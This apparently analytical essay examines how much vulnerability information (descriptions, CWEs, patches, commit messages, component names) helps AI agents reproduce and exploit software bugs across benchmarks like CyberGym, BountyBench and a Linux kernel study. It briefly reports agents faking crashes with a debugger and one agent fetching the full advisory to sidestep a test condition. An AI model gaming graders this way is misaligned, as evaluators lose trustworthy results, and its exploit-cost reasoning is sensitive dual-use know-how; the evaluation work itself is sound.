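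The level 3 score is perhaps the most informative, because the agent had everything anyone could reasonably tell it short of the answer, including a patch that typically changed seven lines in one file. It still solved only about one bug in six, so for this model, missing information was the smaller part of the problem.

More effort sometimes made as much difference as more information. GPT-5 at level 1 solved 7.7% of a 300-bug sample with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning, about the same multiple that GPT-4.1 gained from the description. The team also ran GPT-4.1 at level 1 in four different scaffolds. Each solved between 7.2% and 9.4% of the bugs, but together they solved 18.4% because they mostly solved different ones. Four attempts with only the description did slightly better than one attempt that also had the crash trace and the patch. The budgets differed, but the results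 suggest that an attacker whose advisory has little detail can make up for much of the missing information by trying again in another way.

Researchers disagree about which level is the most realistic. García-Carrasco and colleagues prefer level 1 because, they argue, levels 2 and 3 give away part of the solution. Wang and colleagues present level 3 as the realistic version of a one-day attack. Both levels can be realistic, since an attacker often has the patch, while a developer looking into a vague bug report may have only a description. The crash trace in level 2 comes from running the known PoC, so an outsider would have the trace only if someone had published it.

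### The gap on bugs newer than the model

GPT-4.1 could have read about many of the 1,507 bugs in training. Of 142 bugs disclosed after its knowledge cutoff, the agent solved five (3.5%) at level 0 and eight (5.6%) at level 1, so the description multiplied the score by only 1.6.

Five solved bugs at level 0 and eight at level 1 are too few to show much about whether the description helps. The Wilson intervals for the success rates overlap, running from 1.5% to 8.0% at level 0 and from 2.9% to 10.7% at level 1. Both levels used the same bugs, so the results can also be compared bug by bug. In the case most favourable to the description, the agent that had it solved the same five bugs and three more. Even then, if the description made no difference, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided one time in four.

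Without the description, the model scored about 3.5% on both the older and the newer bugs, which is slight evidence that it was not remembering the older ones. With the description, it scored 9.7% on the older bugs and 5.6% on the newer ones. The description may have helped the model recall something it had read about the older bugs, but Wang and colleagues found that the difference was not statistically significant. The full set is the better guide to how much the description helped, and the results for the newer bugs neither confirm nor contradict it.

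### BountyBench's ladder from nothing to the whole report

BountyBench also has four steps, but they divide up the advisory itself. In the first step, the agent gets the software and instructions to find a serious vulnerability. The second adds the flaw's CWE, which for Lunary is "Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key". The third adds the title of the bounty report, which for Lunary mentions a bug that lets a user delete any organisation's project. In the fourth, the agent gets the whole report.

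Zhang and colleagues tested eight agents, all using models from early 2025 that are now well out of date, and gave each up to three attempts. The agents solved between 0% and 12.5% of the 40 bounties with no information, and between 32.5% and 67.5% with the full report. Across all eight agents, that is 13 successes out of a possible 320 (4%) with no information and 150 (47%) with the report.

Memory can't explain most of the 13 successes. Flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff accounted for $7,920 of the $9,700 in bounties that the agents would have earned.

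The paper shows the success rates for the two middle steps only in a chart, but its text identifies the agents that did clearly better than zero. It also lists what each agent cost to run, and these costs can be added up for the five agents the team built. The costs for Claude Code and Codex can't be used here because the team estimated their split between the steps from the costs of its own agents.

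| Step | Success rate within three attempts | Agents clearly above zero | Cost of running the team's five agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0% to 12.5% | 1 of 8 | $796 |
| CWE | Charted only | 2 of 8 | $711 |
| CWE and title | Charted only | 8 of 8 | $657 |
| Full report | 32.5% to 67.5% | 8 of 8 | $295 |

Adding the CWE brought one more agent clearly above zero, and adding the title brought up the remaining six. The title's effect is not surprising, since a title often includes what an attacker can do and which part of the software is affected, much like a short CVE description. Adding a title may look like a small step, but it can give an agent most of the information in an advisory.

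The title of the bounty for curl, a tool for transferring data, even included the CVE number. Claude Code could fetch web pages, so it retrieved curl's own advisory, asked for details of the vulnerable code and how to exploit it, and then succeeded. The test counted this as a success with only the CWE and title, although the agent was effectively working in the full-advisory condition.

Costs fell at each step, by only 11% when the agents got the CWE but by more than half between the title and the full report. An agent stopped after its first success, so costs fell partly because the agents needed fewer attempts.

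### Knowing only the type of weakness

The second step of BountyBench, the CWE-only condition, tells the agent what kind of mistake to look for but not where, which is roughly the reverse of the component-only condition. How much this helps depends on the CWE. One bounty, in the AI toolkit LangChain, is labeled "XML Entity Expansion", which narrows the search to code that reads XML and describes a well-known attack on it. Four others are labeled "Improper Input Validation", which could apply to almost any code that accepts data from outside.

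Adding the CWE raised the total value of the bounties the eight agents solved from $9,700 to $18,705, an increase of 93%. These totals count a bounty once for every agent that solved it. Counting each bounty only once, the total rose from $5,825 to $8,830, an increase of 52%. The 52% figure better reflects how many more flaws the agents could solve between them, since a bounty programme normally pays for a flaw once.

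Both increases are uncertain because the agents solved so few bounties and the payments range from $40 to $30,485, so one extra success can greatly change an agent's total. Six of the eight agents earned more with the CWE, but Codex with o4-mini dropped from $2,400 to $1,475, and the Gemini agent from $1,080 to $125. A correct hint seems unlikely to make an agent worse, so those two drops are probably luck, and some of the gains may be too.

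An outsider hunting for unknown flaws wouldn't normally have the CWE, because nobody can classify a flaw before finding it. Zhang and colleagues point out that this may not matter much, because there are fewer than 1,000 CWEs and an attacker or bounty hunter could try each one in turn. If so, a CWE-only score gives some idea of what an agent told nothing could do with enough money.

By their figures, Codex with o3, the best agent at this step, cost about $2.44 per bounty with the CWE, for up to three attempts. At that rate, trying 1,000 CWEs would cost about $2,400 per system, or $61,000 for all 25 systems. The agent solved $6,630 worth of bounties with the correct CWEs, so the full search would have lost money at 2025 prices. But the 40 bounties involve only 27 CWEs, and trying just those would have cost about $66 per system, or $1,650 in total, leaving a profit of about $5,000. A bounty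 hunter couldn't know in advance which 27 to choose, but many of them are common types of mistake that anyone would think to include.

This estimate probably makes the strategy look better than it is. In the test, the CWE was always right, and the agent's instructions implied that a flaw of that type existed. In a real search, nearly every hint would be wrong. The agent would spend most of its runs looking for flaws that didn't exist, and those runs might cost more than average because nothing would end them early. It might also report some flaws that weren't real, although it could catch many of these by trying the attack on its own copy.

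A search through 27 CWEs also gives the agent 27 times as many attempts. The four scaffolds in CyberGym show how much extra attempts can help without any new information. To measure what the hints contribute, a tester would have to give the blind agent the same number of attempts, perhaps telling it to look somewhere new each time. Zhang and colleagues compared three attempts with three, which is the right way to measure the value of a correct CWE but doesn't test trying them all.

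### The last step of the ladder changes the task

The first three steps of BountyBench use the same task, called Detect, with a little more text in the instructions each time. The fourth step is a separate task, called Exploit, in which the agent gets more than the report. The rise from 4% to 47% therefore reflects several changes at once.

In the Detect task for Lunary, the agent gets the code, a running copy of the platform and logins for two users. It has to find a flaw and write a script that exploits it and reports whether the attack worked. The grader runs the script on the vulnerable version and on a repaired version for each known flaw. The agent passes if the script succeeds on the vulnerable version and fails on at least one repaired version, so exploiting any known flaw counts. It can also pass by disrupting something the grader monitors, such as the server's availability.

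In the Exploit task, the agent gets the report, the identifier of the project it has to delete and the login it needs. It also gets the script that checks whether the project is gone, which it can read and run before submitting, so it no longer has to decide what counts as a successful attack or write its own test. But it has to achieve that exact result, and another flaw doesn't count.

The stricter goal makes the Exploit task harder, while the checking script and the extra details make it easier. The net effect is probably to make it easier, since 20 of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent's 27 successes on this task came after it had tested its own attack, and testing is simpler when the target result is written down. If so, the report itself accounts for only part of the increase from 4% to 47%. A cleaner experiment would add the report to the Detect instructions and change nothing else.

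CyberGym avoids this problem by using one task and one grader throughout, and its gain is smaller. GPT-4.1 did about five times as well at level 3 as at level 0, while the BountyBench agents did more than 11 times as well with the report as without it. The type of bug probably explains some of this difference too. Once an agent knows that Lunary doesn't check who owns a project, it needs to do little more than send a request to delete one, while exploiting a memory error still requires a carefully built input.

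## What does a test measure when the agent gets only the patch or commit?

A patch-only test mostly measures whether an agent can work out why a code change was needed and then make the old version of the program fail. The patch removes much of the need to search for the bug. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the fixes for 100 real bugs in the Linux kernel. The agent triggered 39 of the bugs when it had only the code changes and 56 when it could also read the developers' commit messages.

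### What an added length check gives away

In an invented example, a program stores photos with captions. It sets aside room for 256 characters, reads the caption's length from the photo file and copies that many characters. A fix adds a check that rejects any file with a caption longer than 256 characters, and the commit message says only "tidy up caption handling".

| Step | What the agent can infer | What it must still discover |
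| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding | The flaw is in the function that copies captions | Whether the rest of the commit matters too |
| Understanding | Older versions copy captions that are too long for the space, which can overwrite whatever comes next | Whether an earlier check already limits the length, which would make the fix a mere precaution |
| Reaching | The caption comes from a photo file | Which file types, settings or user actions lead the program to this function |
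| Triggering | The caption must be longer than 256 characters | How to build a file that the program otherwise accepts |
| Achieving a goal | Almost nothing | What sits next to the caption in memory, and whether overwriting it does more than crash the program |

This fix is unusually revealing because the developers changed the code where the damage happens. In one of the kernel fixes, by contrast, the developers blocked one way of deactivating a "set", an object in the firewall code. The agent concluded that the bug corrupted sets and kept trying to corrupt one. The known exploit corrupts a related object called a chain, which neither the code change nor the commit message mentions. The agent failed on this bug in every setup that Pu and colleagues tried.

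A patch can also fail to remove the flaw completely. The agents that Wang and colleagues tested on CyberGym came across 17 such incomplete patches while trying to reproduce old bugs. An agent that studies a patch closely is well placed to notice this, but CyberGym's grader gives no credit for an input that still crashes the patched version. In *SEC-bench Pro*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that such a grader can reject a valid input that triggers the same vulnerability by a route the patch didn't cover.

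### One hundred kernel fixes

The 100 bugs came from KernelCTF, a Google programme that rewards researchers for demonstrating exploits against the kernel. For each bug, the agent received the commit that fixed it, including the commit message, the kernel's source code and a running kernel built from the commit just before the fix. It could browse the code, run commands on the test machine and inspect the kernel's memory with a debugger, but it had no internet access. Each run was limited to ten hours.

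The agent only had to trigger the bug. Pu and colleagues built the kernel with a tool that reports memory corruption as soon as it happens, which made it easier to see when the bug had been triggered. Their script counted any kernel crash as a success, and for the stronger model's first run they also read the logs to confirm that the crash came from the right bug. They marked four cases as failures because an agent had used the debugger to fake a crash.

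The stronger model, GPT-5.1 Codex Max on its highest reasoning setting, triggered 56 bugs. It averaged $4.02 and 19 minutes per bug. GPT-5.1 Codex on a medium setting triggered 47. Remembering the bugs from training data probably explains little of these results. Codex Max succeeded on 59% of the bugs from before its knowledge cutoff and 52% of the later ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

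The team then took away one thing at a time.

| What the team removed | GPT-5.1 Codex Max | GPT-5.1 Codex |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 56% | 47% |
| Nothing (repeat run) | 52% | Not run |
| The debugger | 55% | 47% |
| General advice on how to approach the task | 50% | 46% |
| Command-line tools for particular parts of the kernel | 46% | 50% |
| The commit messages | 39% | 36% |

Removing the commit messages was the only change that lowered both models' scores by more than a few points. Codex Max triggered 23 bugs only when it had the message and six only when it didn't. If messages made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 430 tries. The weaker model's split was 18 to seven, which would occur about once in 23. The real drop may be slightly larger, because the team doesn't describe checking by hand that the crashes triggered without messages came from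 the right bugs.

The messages also helped Codex Max more than another attempt did. Having them let it trigger 17 more bugs, while a second run with them added seven, bringing the total to 63. A third run on the remaining bugs added one, and further runs added none.

Codex Max scored 56% with commit messages and 39% without them. Only the 39% is patch-only in the strict sense, because a commit message can amount to a description of the vulnerability, as it does in CyberGym. The 56% is still realistic for an attacker watching an open-source project, who can read the messages too. The 39% better fits someone studying code from a phone manufacturer that publishes its changes without explanation.

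### How much the commit message says

Pu and colleagues sorted the 100 messages by how much they disclosed. These are the results for Codex Max:

| What the message disclosed | Bugs | Triggered with the message | Triggered without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No sign of a bug that anyone could trigger | 13 | 6 (46%) | 6 (46%) |
| That such a bug exists, but not how to trigger it | 79 | 44 (56%) | 29 (37%) |
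| Steps for triggering the bug | 8 | 6 (75%) | 4 (50%) |

With the messages, the success rate rises with the amount disclosed. Without them, the rates are 46%, 37% and 50%, with no clear trend. This suggests that the messages themselves probably made most of the difference, rather than developers writing more about bugs that are easy to trigger. The first and last groups are small, so one or two bugs either way would change their rates a lot.

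Most of the gain came from the middle group, where the messages gave no steps to follow. Apparently, just reading a sentence or two about what the developers thought was wrong helps an agent a good deal.

### Why the agents failed

Thirteen of the bugs that no setup triggered had public write-ups, so the team could compare the agent's reasoning with the real cause. In eight cases, the agent misunderstood the bug or understood only part of it. In two, it couldn't get the timing right, and in three, the test environment caused the failure.

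Across the whole set, Codex Max also did worse on race conditions, which are bugs that appear only when two operations overlap in a particular way. It triggered 29% of the 24 race conditions and 64% of the other bugs. A patch may show which operations need to be kept apart, but the agent still has to make them overlap in the way that triggers the bug.

Reaching the relevant code seems to have been less of a problem. In 29 of its failed runs, Codex Max set breakpoints, which pause the kernel at chosen lines, and the kernel hit at least one in each of those runs. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the agent chose the lines, and an agent with the wrong theory could easily reach the wrong code.

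By contrast, the small Qwen models that worked from CyberGym's descriptions more often failed to build the input than to understand the bug. This makes sense, because a description usually states the bug's cause, while an agent given only a patch has to work it out. Part of the difference must also come from the software, because the Qwen models weren't working on kernel bugs.

A comparison with an older tool, SyzDirect, gives some idea of what the agent gains by understanding a patch. SyzDirect is a directed fuzzer, which uses a patch only to select the code to target and then sends the kernel huge numbers of semi-random inputs. It triggered 42 of the 100 bugs in its own study, with ten runs on each. Pu and colleagues could rebuild 85 of those bugs, and their agent, Codex Max, triggered 57 of them in an average of 17 minutes, while SyzDirect's successes took almost 12 hours. The agent would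 still have led 57 to 42 if it had failed on all 15 bugs they couldn't rebuild. An earlier fuzzing project had found all of these bugs, which should have favoured SyzDirect. But the agent could read the commit messages and SyzDirect could not, so the agent's lead doesn't come from the code changes alone.

### Picking the fix out of ordinary changes

In all of these runs, the agent knew it was looking at a security fix, and its instructions were to keep going until it reproduced the vulnerability. An attacker watching a repository has to find the fix first, among new features, documentation corrections and repairs of harmless bugs. A test that mixes fixes with ordinary changes therefore measures whether the agent can both find a fix and understand it, and it should count false alarms.

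The cost of triggering a bug can depend heavily on whether someone has already picked out the commits that fix vulnerabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that one commit in 50 is such a fix and that an attacker runs the agent on every commit. A failed run with Codex Max cost $5.96 on average and a run on a real fix cost $4.02, so 50 commits would cost about $296. With a 56% chance of success on the real fix, each triggered bug would cost roughly $530, compared with about $7 when the agent is given only real fixes. A sensible attacker would first have a cheap model discard the obviously harmless changes, and the cost would then depend mainly on how well that model did.

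This also limits what we can learn from the kernel results about vague commit messages. A disguised message is meant to keep people from noticing that a change concerns security, and the agent already knew that it did. Codex Max triggered six of the 13 bugs whose messages gave no hint of a problem, but that is only limited support for what Ressler told Chrome developers, that disguising a fix wouldn't stop attackers.

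### When there is only a compiled program

Companies that sell closed-source software don't publish commits, so an outsider has to compare the compiled program before and after an update. Compiled code usually lacks descriptive function names, and one update may combine a security fix with hundreds of other changes. The agent must find the relevant difference and then work out what it means, so the test also measures reverse engineering.

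Agents that have to do this extra work don't always score lower. In the test by Wijayadi and colleagues, Codex with GPT-5.6 triggered 88% of the bugs from compiled versions alone, more than twice what Codex Max managed from kernel source code without messages. The newer model and the different software could account for the whole gap. To measure how much source code helps, a tester would have to give the same agent the same fixes both as source code and in compiled form.

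### The commit that introduced the bug

Some tests instead give the agent the commit that created the vulnerability. An agent that reads a fix can see what was missing. In the photo program, the commit that first added captions might be hundreds of lines long, and the agent would have to notice that it lacked a length check, as would a reviewer checking new code before release. In terms of information, this test is closer to a component-only test with a fairly small component than to one that provides the fix.

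The largest example is the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the 2025 final, seven teams entered systems that searched open-source software for bugs and tried to repair them. The organisers had planted most of the bugs. The systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. They combined language models with fuzzing and other tools, so their results don't show what a model could do alone.

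The final had two main types of task. In a full scan, the system received a whole codebase and, according to lkmidas (2025), who took part, could score with any vulnerability in it. In a delta scan, it received the original code and a commit to analyse (*All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain*, 2025), and the target vulnerability had to appear only after the commit was applied (*PatchIsland*, 2026). In both types, the system also received harnesses, small programs that feed inputs to one part of the software, which saved it some of the work of reaching the flaw.

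Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that the organisers planted bugs in changes of 163 to 1,407 lines. A typical fix in CyberGym changes seven lines. Some delta tasks had no planted bug, so the systems couldn't assume there was something to find. But those changes were much larger, from about 3,200 lines to more than a million, so a system could have made a good guess from size alone about whether a task had a planted bug.

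The official totals Carney presented in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* credit the teams together with 54 of 70 planted bugs. They don't separate the task types, so they don't show how much the commit helped. Zhang, Park and colleagues, who count 63 bugs in the scored tasks, offer a partial comparison. They ran an ordinary fuzzer on the 63 under good conditions, and it found 34. The teams found 22 of the 29 it missed, 15 in delta tasks and seven in full scans. The researchers take this as a sign that the systems could use a code change to aim their search.

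The split of 15 to seven is less convincing once the failures are included. The fuzzer and the teams both missed seven bugs, at least two of them in delta tasks. If the other five were all in full scans, the assumption most favorable to the idea that commits help, the teams found 15 of 17 hard bugs in delta tasks and seven of 12 in full scans. Even then, a gap that wide would occur by chance about one time in 11.

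The two types of task also used different bugs, and no system in the final was given the same bug both with and without the commit. But the systems had only six hours for a delta scan, compared with 12 for a full one, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account of its system, so the commits may have helped more than the counts suggest.

### Patch alone or description alone?

At CyberGym's level 3, the agent gets a description and a crash trace along with the patch. Both can name the vulnerable function, as Lee and colleagues point out, and the description usually gives the cause as well. The function and the cause are what a patch reveals best, so at level 3 the patch can often only confirm them and show exactly what the developers changed. The gain from adding the patch at this level therefore probably understates how much a patch would help on its own.

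In the kernel experiment, the agent always has the patch and the team varies the text. Adding a message to the patch gained Codex Max 17 points. In a separate experiment, adding a patch to a description and a crash trace gained GPT-4.1 four points. The models, bugs and starting points differed, so the sizes of the two gains can't be compared directly. But both additions helped, so neither the patch nor the text makes the other redundant.

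Neither Pu and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues compared a patch alone with a description alone on the same bugs. The kernel experiment already has a result for patches without commit messages, 39%. Giving the agent the commit messages without the code changes would complete the comparison. At the average cost of the original runs, trying all 100 bugs with Codex Max would cost about $400.

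## What does a test measure when the agent is told only which component is affected?

A component-only test measures how well an agent recognises and exploits a flaw once it has been told where to look. The agent has less code to search, and it can usually infer that there is a bug to find, because testers pick components that contain one. Someone who reads an early notice like Project Zero's has both advantages, but an auditor assigned one module has only the smaller search, since the module may have no bugs.

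### How far the name narrows the search

The median codebase in CyberGym has 387,491 lines. An agent that knows the bug is in one 3,000-line component has 387,491 / 3,000 ≈ 129 times less code to search. If every line is equally likely to contain the bug, knowing the component provides log₂ 129 ≈ 7 bits of information, the same as seven yes-or-no answers that each rule out half of the remaining code.

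That assumption is crude, because a file that reads data from the internet is a much better place to look than a list of constants, and a decent agent can tell them apart. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for unknown flaws in which Anthropic's model first ranked each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. The search then started with the most promising files. If an agent would have given the right component a one-in-ten chance anyway, naming it adds only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. If the bug is somewhere the agent would be very unlikely to look, naming the component can add far more than 7 bits.

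The calculation also ignores code outside the component, which the agent may have to read to understand the bug. It measures how much the tester disclosed, which may have little to do with how much the score rises, since some current agents cope well with large codebases. According to *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026), Claude Code with the GLM-5.3 model succeeds on 84.5% of CyberGym's tasks, compared with 22% for GPT-5 in 2025.

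### Checking with a patched copy

A tester can also give the agent patched copies of the same components, with the same instructions, and count the false reports to see how much of a score comes from knowing that a bug exists. An agent that understands the code should report the bug only in the unpatched copy, while one that assumes every component has a bug will report one in both.

Suppose a codebase has 129 components, one of which contains a bug. The agent flags the vulnerable component 90% of the time, which sounds excellent, but it also flags clean components 80% of the time. If it goes through the whole codebase, we should expect 0.9 correct flags and 128 × 0.8 ≈ 102 false ones. The chance that any given flag is right is

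0.9 / (0.9 + 102.4) ≈ 0.9%

while a component picked at random would be right 0.8% of the time. The agent's 90% detection rate is almost worthless here. If it flagged only 5% of the clean components, it would raise about six false alarms and one flag in eight would be right, with the same detection rate.

The example assumes that the agent flags all clean code equally often. A patched copy is probably harder to judge correctly than most clean code, because it looks almost the same as the vulnerable version. Patched copies are good for testing whether the agent understands the flaw, but the tester also needs ordinary components from elsewhere in the codebase to estimate how many false reports a full search would produce.

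Current models still have trouble with patched code. *SBVUL* (Pinzger, Stengg and Macho, 2026) tested four models, including Claude Opus 5.5, on 200 pairs of functions from before and after a fix. Depending on the model, the paper's system pointed to the right statement and explained it acceptably in 26% to 73% of the vulnerable functions, but it also flagged 23% to 61% of the patched ones. Even a model with the best figure from each range, 73% and 23%, would raise about 29 false alarms in the 129-component example, and only one flag in 41 would be right.

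### One command handler or all of them

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, the security researcher Heelan (2025) tested what happens when a model gets more code around the same bug. He had already found the bug by hand in the login code of ksmbd, a file-sharing server inside the Linux kernel. It lets the server keep using a piece of memory after releasing it. The model was OpenAI's o3, which is now well out of date. It had no tools, so it wasn't strictly an agent. Heelan ran it 100 times on each amount of code, and each time it read the code and wrote a report.

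| Code that o3 received | Lines | Found the known bug | Reported no bug | False reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One command handler, with supporting code | about 3,300 | 8 | 66 | 28 |
| All the command handlers, with supporting code | about 12,000 | 1 | Not stated | Not stated |

The first row adds up to 102, so either at least one figure is slightly off or some runs fell into two groups. With 3.6 times as much code, the hit rate fell from 8% to 1%. A gap that wide would occur by chance about once in 29 tries, so the drop is probably real, but its size is hard to estimate from a single hit.

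o3 got more help than the name of a component. Heelan told it which type of bug to look for. For the smaller version, he also included functions up to three calls deep, because that was how deep this bug went. A program that prepared every handler automatically wouldn't know where to stop. He also urged the model to report nothing rather than risk a false alarm, and still only eight of its 36 reports were right.

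The results suggest that giving the model code in small pieces is more efficient. In the smaller version, o3 read about 27,000 tokens per run and found the bug once every 12.5 runs, or roughly 340,000 tokens per find. In the larger version, it found the bug once in 100 runs of about 100,000 tokens each, or 10 million tokens in total. Going through the handlers one by one would therefore use less input if there were fewer than about 30 of that size.

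False reports would accumulate, though. With a hypothetical 20 handlers, 12.5 runs on each would produce one hit on average and about 70 false reports, if the other handlers produced false reports at the same rate. Heelan didn't test that, or try a patched copy.

His experiment also shows how a patched-copy control can go wrong. One report from the larger version described a similar, previously unreported bug in the code for logging off. A grader that checked only for the known bug would have counted that report as false. Reading the report, he realised that his proposed fix for the first bug didn't fully work. A patched copy made with that fix would still have been vulnerable, so the control would have marked o3's correct reports as false.

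### Smaller models and the Mythos bugs

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but restricted access to it because it was so good at finding and exploiting unknown flaws. Carlini and colleagues described a few of its discoveries in detail, including a 27-year-old bug in the OpenBSD operating system. In another, FreeBSD copies a login credential from the network into a fixed-size space without checking that it fits.

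Within days, Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, claimed that small, cheap models could do much of the same analysis. He is the chief scientist of AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding flaws. He isolated the faulty FreeBSD function, explained that it handles credentials from the network and gave it to eight models. All eight spotted the problem. On the subtler OpenBSD bug, only one of the eight worked out the whole chain of errors, even though the prompt gave more help. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* points out that this prompt told the models to consider how two comparison macros behave when sequence numbers wrap around, which is central to that bug. Fort concluded that the advantage in AI security lies in the system around the model.

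One objection is that choosing the code was the hard part. A commenter in the forum thread *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the models' task to searching for a needle after nearly all the hay has been removed. Fort wrote that his results were an upper bound on how well the models would do in a fully autonomous search.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested the objection. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, gave five models the whole file containing each bug and then only the faulty function, with eight runs per model in each case. On the FreeBSD bug, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ranked the right function first and explained at least part of the mechanism in two of their 16 combined runs with the whole file, and in all 16 with the function alone. On the OpenBSD bug, the five models made the right function their main finding in one of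 40 whole-file runs. With the function alone, four of the models usually identified at least two of the bug's three parts, although DeepSeek R1 once described the bug correctly and then concluded that the code was safe.

Both versions of this test are component-only, but the FreeBSD file has 1,653 lines and the function has about 58. The second version therefore narrowed the search by a factor of about 29, which accounted for nearly all of the difference between failure and success for two strong models. "Component-only" means little unless the tester also reports the component's size.

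Semgrep asked the models to find "the vulnerability", which implied that one existed, and didn't test them on patched copies. A reader named Chase Brower did give the patched FreeBSD function to GPT-OSS-20b, one of Fort's smallest models, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions. They flagged the vulnerable function in 18 of 18 runs and the patched one in 12 of 18. Many of the false reports relied on the credential's length being negative, which the code doesn't allow.

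In the 129-component example, those rates would give one correct flag and about 85 false ones. The perfect detection rate shows that the models could describe the bug, but a report from most of them was weak evidence that the bug was there. GPT-OSS-120b was an exception and gave the right answer in all six of its runs.

### Can a program hand over every component?

Fort, in *System Over Model*, answered that nobody needs to choose the code, because a program can go through all of it. This is a fair point, and Anthropic's method is similar. Carlini and colleagues told each Mythos agent to focus on a different file and made about 1,000 runs on OpenBSD for under $20,000. The run that found the 27-year-old bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. The search as a whole was blind, because each agent had the name of a component but no assurance that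 it contained a bug.

Fort's scanner gives each file to a cheap model, which writes a briefing on it, lists possible bugs and then reviews its own list several times. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes a variation in which the testers named the file, the model divided it into chunks, and a separate agent examined each chunk. The FreeBSD bug was in chunk 30 of 42. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security blogger clearbluejar ran Fort's scanner with two small open models on the roughly 50 files of the subsystem that contains the bug.

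The table compares the tests on the FreeBSD bug. The bits measure how much each test narrowed the search from the whole FreeBSD kernel of about 7.5 million lines, assuming every line is equally likely to contain the bug.

| Test | What the testers chose | Bits | Bug found | False reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fort, first test | One function | 17 | 18 of 18 runs | 12 of 18 runs on the patched copy |
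| Semgrep, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | One function | 17 | 16 of 16 runs | Not tested |
| Semgrep, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | One file | 12 | 2 of 16 runs | Not tested |
| Vidoc Security, same two models | One file, which the model split up | 12 | 6 of 6 runs | Not stated |
| Fort, scanner | One file | 12 | 13 of 18 runs | 1 of 18 runs on the patched copy, counting only this bug |
| clearbluejar, scanner | About 50 files | 9 | 0 of 2 runs | 29 of 30 final findings in the first run |

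Fort's scanner seems to have beaten the strong models in Semgrep's whole-file test, even without GPT-5.4, which was in both tests. The scanner's five smaller models found the bug in 10 of 15 runs, compared with two of 16 in Semgrep's test. The scanner's briefing and its prompts, which Fort had tuned for memory errors, may explain some of the difference, but the scoring probably explains more. Semgrep gave full credit only when the bug was the main finding. Opus 4.6 mentioned the right function as a secondary or corrected finding in seven of its eight runs, and counting those would raise Semgrep's result to nine of 16.

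Fort's one false report in 18 runs also looks better than it is, because he counted only reports of the known bug. A scanner that reported five other nonexistent bugs in the patched file would have passed.

Fort's scan of the entire kernel is a better test of the reply. The scanner covered roughly 35,000 files in ten hours, and all the work for the article cost under $100. If the scanner had flagged clean files as often as the models in his first test flagged the patched function, it would have produced about 23,000 false reports. Hundreds of findings remained after its review. If that means 500, it flagged about 1.4% of the files, far below the rate in his first test. Fort then examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked findings with coding assistants, and some were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the security team was investigating another that had been in the code for about 26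 years.

So the reply is partly right. A cheap model that sees every file can lead people to new bugs, which no test on pre-selected code could have shown. But Fort doesn't say how many of the 30 to 40 were real, and a serious bug ranked 200th would have gone unread. AISLE later reported that FreeBSD credited it in three security advisories and Anthropic in three during the same release cycle. That is good evidence for AISLE's full system, but it doesn't show how well a simple scanner with a cheap model would do.

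The results from clearbluejar are less encouraging. With the model Gemma 4 31B, the scanner listed 157 possible bugs and kept 30 after review. Only one was real, and it wasn't the FreeBSD bug. At that rate the whole kernel would produce 21,000 findings, though the true number would surely be lower because the scanner flags code that handles network requests more often than most code. Adding a stage that checked whether an attacker could reach each flaw cut the 30 findings to five. When given a report of the FreeBSD bug, that stage kept it in all five runs.

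In repeat runs on the right file, Gemma found the bug 17 times out of 17, so its original miss was bad luck. Repeating the scan helps only if you know which file to scan. Someone searching a whole kernel would have to rescan everything, and each pass would produce new false reports.

False reports matter less when a machine can check them. Carlini and colleagues had their agents run the software with a tool that detects memory errors. They tested an earlier model, Opus 4.6, this way and reported 112 bugs to the developers of the Firefox browser, all of them real. A test that requires a working PoC or exploit also filters out false reports. An agent that suspects code that has no bug wastes time on it but can't score, so the tester should count the time spent on failed attempts as well as the successes. The filter works less well for flaws that don't crash anything, such as a missing permission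 check, and it discards real bugs that the agent can't trigger.

### When the setup gives the component away

A tester can reveal the component without mentioning it in the prompt. In CyberGym, the program that the agent can run is one that the known PoC crashes. Many projects have several such entry programs, each leading into different code. The 431 projects that Wang and colleagues searched for new bugs had 1,748 entry programs, about four each. If a project has four equally likely entry programs and the agent receives only the one that reaches the bug, the choice reveals 2 bits of information about where the bug is. This can happen even at level 0, the blind level. The hint can be much bigger in a project like FFmpeg, which handles many video formats, because a program that reads only one format rules out most of the code for the others.

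Anthropic's internal test avoids this problem by using every entry point in about 1,000 projects, roughly 7,000 in total. Carlini and colleagues ran each of their models once per entry point. Each run still has a narrow target, but the choice of target doesn't reveal where the bugs are. Mythos Preview caused a little over 600 crashes, so more than 90% of its runs produced none. An agent that receives only entry points with known bugs is never tested on targets that may have no bug to find.

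Accounts and settings can be hints too. In BountyBench, the two user logins for Lunary hint at a flaw in the separation between accounts, even when the prompt doesn't mention it. A website set up with a single plugin points to that plugin about as clearly as a sentence in the prompt would. An easy check is to show a model only the list of supplied programs, accounts and settings, and ask it to guess the faulty component. If it guesses right much more often than chance, the test isn't really blind.

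## What counts as success when the agent is told nothing?

An agent that is told nothing may exploit a real bug that the testers didn't have in mind. Whether that counts as a success depends on the grader, so scores from two such tests can measure different things. In CVE-Bench, one agent scored higher without the vulnerability descriptions than with them, because the grader also accepted exploits of easier bugs than the ones described.

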